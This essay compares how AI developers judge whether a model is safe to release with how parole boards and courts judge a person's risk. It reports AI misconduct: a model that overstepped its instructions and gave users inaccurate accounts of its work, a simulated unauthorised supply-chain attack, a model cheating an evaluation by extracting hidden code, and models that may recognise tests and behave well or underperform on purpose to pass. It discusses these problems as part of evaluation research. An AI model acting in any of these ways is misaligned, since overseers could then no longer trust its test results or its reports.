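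OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it had scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of the model's conduct, because the model had not met the company's safety and alignment standards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. The model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission and did not always tell users accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It had improved in that it was less inclined to give up when a task got hard, but this may be part of the problem, since a model that doesn't give up easily may also push past a limit.

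OpenAI had released the original Astra less than four weeks earlier, despite its Critical cyber rating. Safeguards can explain the difference, because limiting who can use a hacking function does much less to stop a model from overstepping its instructions during ordinary work for an honest customer.

The decision about GPT-6.1 is the closest AI equivalent of a parole refusal. Like many parole decisions, it was made without a public cut-off. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but in her reported remarks she didn't say how often it misbehaved or what rate would have been acceptable.

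How a model tends to behave also depends on the situation, as it does with a person. In OpenAI's own tasks based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in other simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, Mint reported. Both results can be right, so it would be a mistake to treat "safer than its predecessor" as a fixed property of a model, as courts did with dangerousness in people.

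### There are almost no disasters to count

Fazel and colleagues' 2012 review of risk assessment instruments included 5,879 people who went on to offend (Medical Xpress, 2012). Catastrophes caused by AI models have no usable base rate. To calculate a positive predictive value (PPV) for the label "dangerous model", researchers would need many models that developers had labelled dangerous and released anyway, and a count of how many led to a disaster. Developers have released only a few such models, and they add safeguards to the models they label, which changes the outcome.

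One disaster would not be enough to estimate reliably how often AI models cause them. If one model in 50 had caused a disaster, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from well under 1% to about 11%. Even a precise rate might not apply to the next model, because it would differ from all 50.

Developers therefore measure something earlier on the route to harm, such as how well a model answers questions about laboratory work. Like arrest, this is a proxy that can fail to track the outcome people care about.

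In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well good scores on such tests carry over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They set the participants goals, such as keeping a line of human cells alive, but gave them no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

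The main outcome was whether participants finished three tasks that model making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use as a tool. Four of the 77 people with language models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results favour the models. Of the participants who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the rest, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a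 typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

Tests on a computer gave a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose about three and a half times.)

Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the users. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. In their review of algorithms in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish how well an algorithm performs alone from how well a person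 performs with its help. OpenAI's written biology tests measure the model alone, but its "High" threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model.

The trial gives little reassurance about current models because it used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst case. A group led by experts might also benefit far more from the same model. But the trial does show that a model can score above the experts on a test and still have little or no measurable effect on whether beginners finish the job.

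### One model, three results

A capability score can also depend heavily on how the tester scores it. METR tries to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result under three rules:

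| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all the figures come from the same attempts by the same model. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job, but extracting the hidden code shows an ability that matters to someone who worries that a model could get around security controls.

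METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so the evaluation designed to measure the capability didn't settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR still concluded that the model fell short, and that may well be right. It based this conclusion on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in what models can do, much as a parole board falls back on the rest of the file.

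Criminal justice has a milder form of the same problem, since definitions of reoffending differ. But researchers have thousands of cases, so they can at least measure the rate under each definition fairly precisely.

### A subject that can be copied, and may notice the test

Developers can run the same model 1,000 times from the same starting point. This gives them a large advantage over parole boards, which can't release the same man repeatedly to measure his risk. If the model deceives the user in four of those runs, its own rate of deception in that situation is about 0.4%.

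For AI models, the reference class problem is about which situations a test result applies to. METR believes that cheating rates can depend on a task's exact wording, so 1,000 runs of one task may reveal little about the next. A model's surroundings also keep changing after the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* gives the example of a model that later uses other models as tools. Because people keep finding new ways to use a model, an old test may understate its risk, whereas an old score tends to exaggerate a person's risk.

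A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a harder problem. Daniel can't change his score by behaving well for an afternoon, because it depends only on his record. Testing a model's conduct is more like interviewing a prisoner who knows what the parole board wants to hear. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, classified traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, but real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time. The news site Transformer described Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, and raised the concern that it might behave well to pass.

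Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy if a deceptive model can recognise the test. Suppose a trustworthy model passes 99% of the time, and a deceptive one that recognises the test passes 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is deceptive by the likelihood ratio, 95/99, or about 0.96, so it is almost worthless as evidence. If the deceptive model couldn't recognise the test and passed only 10% of the time, a pass would cut those odds to about a tenth of what they were. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so a pass could be strong evidence or almost none.

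METR found the bad behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their bad behaviour. This makes some sense, but it means that no result would be clearly good news for a developer unless outsiders could also examine how the developer trained and monitored the model. METR says that checking this would take deep access to internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide.

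### Checking forecasts against what happened

The nearest AI counterpart to a validation study is OpenAI's deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's reply, and has the new model write another. It measures how often the new replies contain a given kind of misconduct, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, it measures the same thing in the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

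Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct. It also made forecasts after the fact for related models, and the whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. By comparison, the Static-99 tables were off by a factor of 1.9 in the larger American study. OpenAI's worst errors were much larger than its median, roughly tenfold by its own account.

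Ordinary safety tests did poorly by this standard. When a rate of misconduct changed by at least half between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts, a kind OpenAI has been using in its launch decisions, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Such prompts are mainly meant to show what a model does under pressure, and they can do that well even if they predict everyday rates poorly.

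The method also reduces the problem of selective labels, which is a real gain for common misconduct. OpenAI can replay old conversations with a model it never releases, whereas a prison can't find out what a detained man would have done if released.

The comparison doesn't extend to catastrophes. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion.

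OpenAI also ran this study on its own models. Designers of risk assessment instruments have tended to report better accuracy than independent researchers, and AI developers have the same incentives. Outsiders find AI developers' results harder to check, because they need the company's cooperation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions, but it also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

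When OpenAI repeated its simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. An outside auditor could still use the WildChat-based simulation to catch a large discrepancy without needing permission to see private conversations.

### Who pays for a mistake

A wrong prediction about Daniel could mean he spends four months in jail. Delaying an AI model doesn't take away anyone's liberty, but the developer loses revenue and users go without the product. That loss can matter, since some users would have fixed a software flaw or sped up medical research with the model.

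This changes how much danger should be enough. On Stevenson and Mayson's survey figures, a month in jail requires near certainty of an aggravated assault. Suppose instead that delaying a model for a month does one ten-thousandth as much harm as the disaster it would prevent. By the same weighing of harms, a chance above one in 10,000 is then enough. (If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model anyway, the delay prevents less and the threshold rises.)

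By the same reasoning, some very inaccurate restrictions are acceptable. If one user in 100,000 would misuse an advanced hacking function, withholding it from everyone inconveniences 99,999 people for each one it stops. Detaining people at that ratio would be deeply unjust, but limiting software this way may be reasonable, particularly if professionals who need the function can apply for it.

Wrongly releasing an AI model is also worse than wrongly paroling one person, because the mistake applies to every copy of the model. A developer can withdraw or alter a model that runs on its own servers, as a probation service can recall an offender, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) or someone has stolen them.

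### What does passing a test prove?

The strongest case for caution is *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), which argues that an evaluation can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a system has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have failed because the testers used the wrong prompt, allowed too little time or provided poor tools.

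Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one test, it exploited 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Astra's weaker results in Irregular's test, where it had no public internet access, may be another example.

A failed attempt is still some evidence. If skilled, well-funded testers can't get an unrestricted model to help with an attack, an amateur using the public version probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse, provided the testers are better than the attackers. They doubt current testers are, and a hostile government might outspend any of them. They think the argument fails completely for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester had found, or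 deliberately do badly in tests.

They also wrote that there was not even a theoretical approach to measuring a model's propensities. That now looks too sweeping, because OpenAI has since forecast rates of common misconduct and checked those forecasts. But the claim still applies to rare behaviour and to behaviour that a model hides, the cases they cared about most.

Barnett and Thiergart recommend that a developer set "conservative red lines", thresholds well below the level it believes to be dangerous, and stop development when a model crosses one until it can make a more principled case for safety. OpenAI took a weaker version of this approach with Astra. It restricted its work on the model without waiting for proof of danger, but later released it with safeguards.

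Early thresholds make sense when a pause has few drawbacks, the possible harm is enormous and the test is known to understate ability. But Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody understands AI systems well enough to guarantee their safety, and they admit they have no adequate answer to what should replace evaluations. A developer that stopped under their rule might therefore have no way to show that it could safely start again.

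English prisoners serving sentences of imprisonment for public protection are in a similar position, since they have to satisfy the Parole Board that they are safe. This is unjust to a prisoner, because he has a right to liberty and the doubt isn't his fault. A model has no comparable claim in these decisions, so putting the burden of proof on its developer is much easier to defend. There is still the practical objection that a company under commercial pressure is likely to abandon a condition it doesn't know how to meet, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause. A red line would be more likely to last if it came with a list of the evidence that would allow work to resume.

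### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about measurement apply well to AI models. METR's three results for one model are a reason for testers to choose their scoring rule before they see the answers, and to publish the results under the other rules if the choice makes a large difference. OpenAI's practice of registering forecasts is worth copying, especially if someone outside the company counts the outcomes. Developers should also explain their cut-offs. OpenAI decided where to set its indicative thresholds in biology, just as someone decided where to set the cut-off for Daniel's violence flag, and the thresholds don't show how much more likely an attack becomes when a model passes one.

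The standards for confining people do not transfer to AI models. A court could reasonably refuse to detain anyone based on a label that is usually wrong. A regulator that applied the same rule to AI models could never restrict one, because nobody can calculate how often the label "dangerous model" is right.

Courts also should not adopt the standard AI developers use to restrict models. OpenAI restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out a catastrophe, and if the restriction was unnecessary, it only delayed some work. No judge can rule out that a defendant will hurt someone, so a court that applied this standard would have to detain every defendant.
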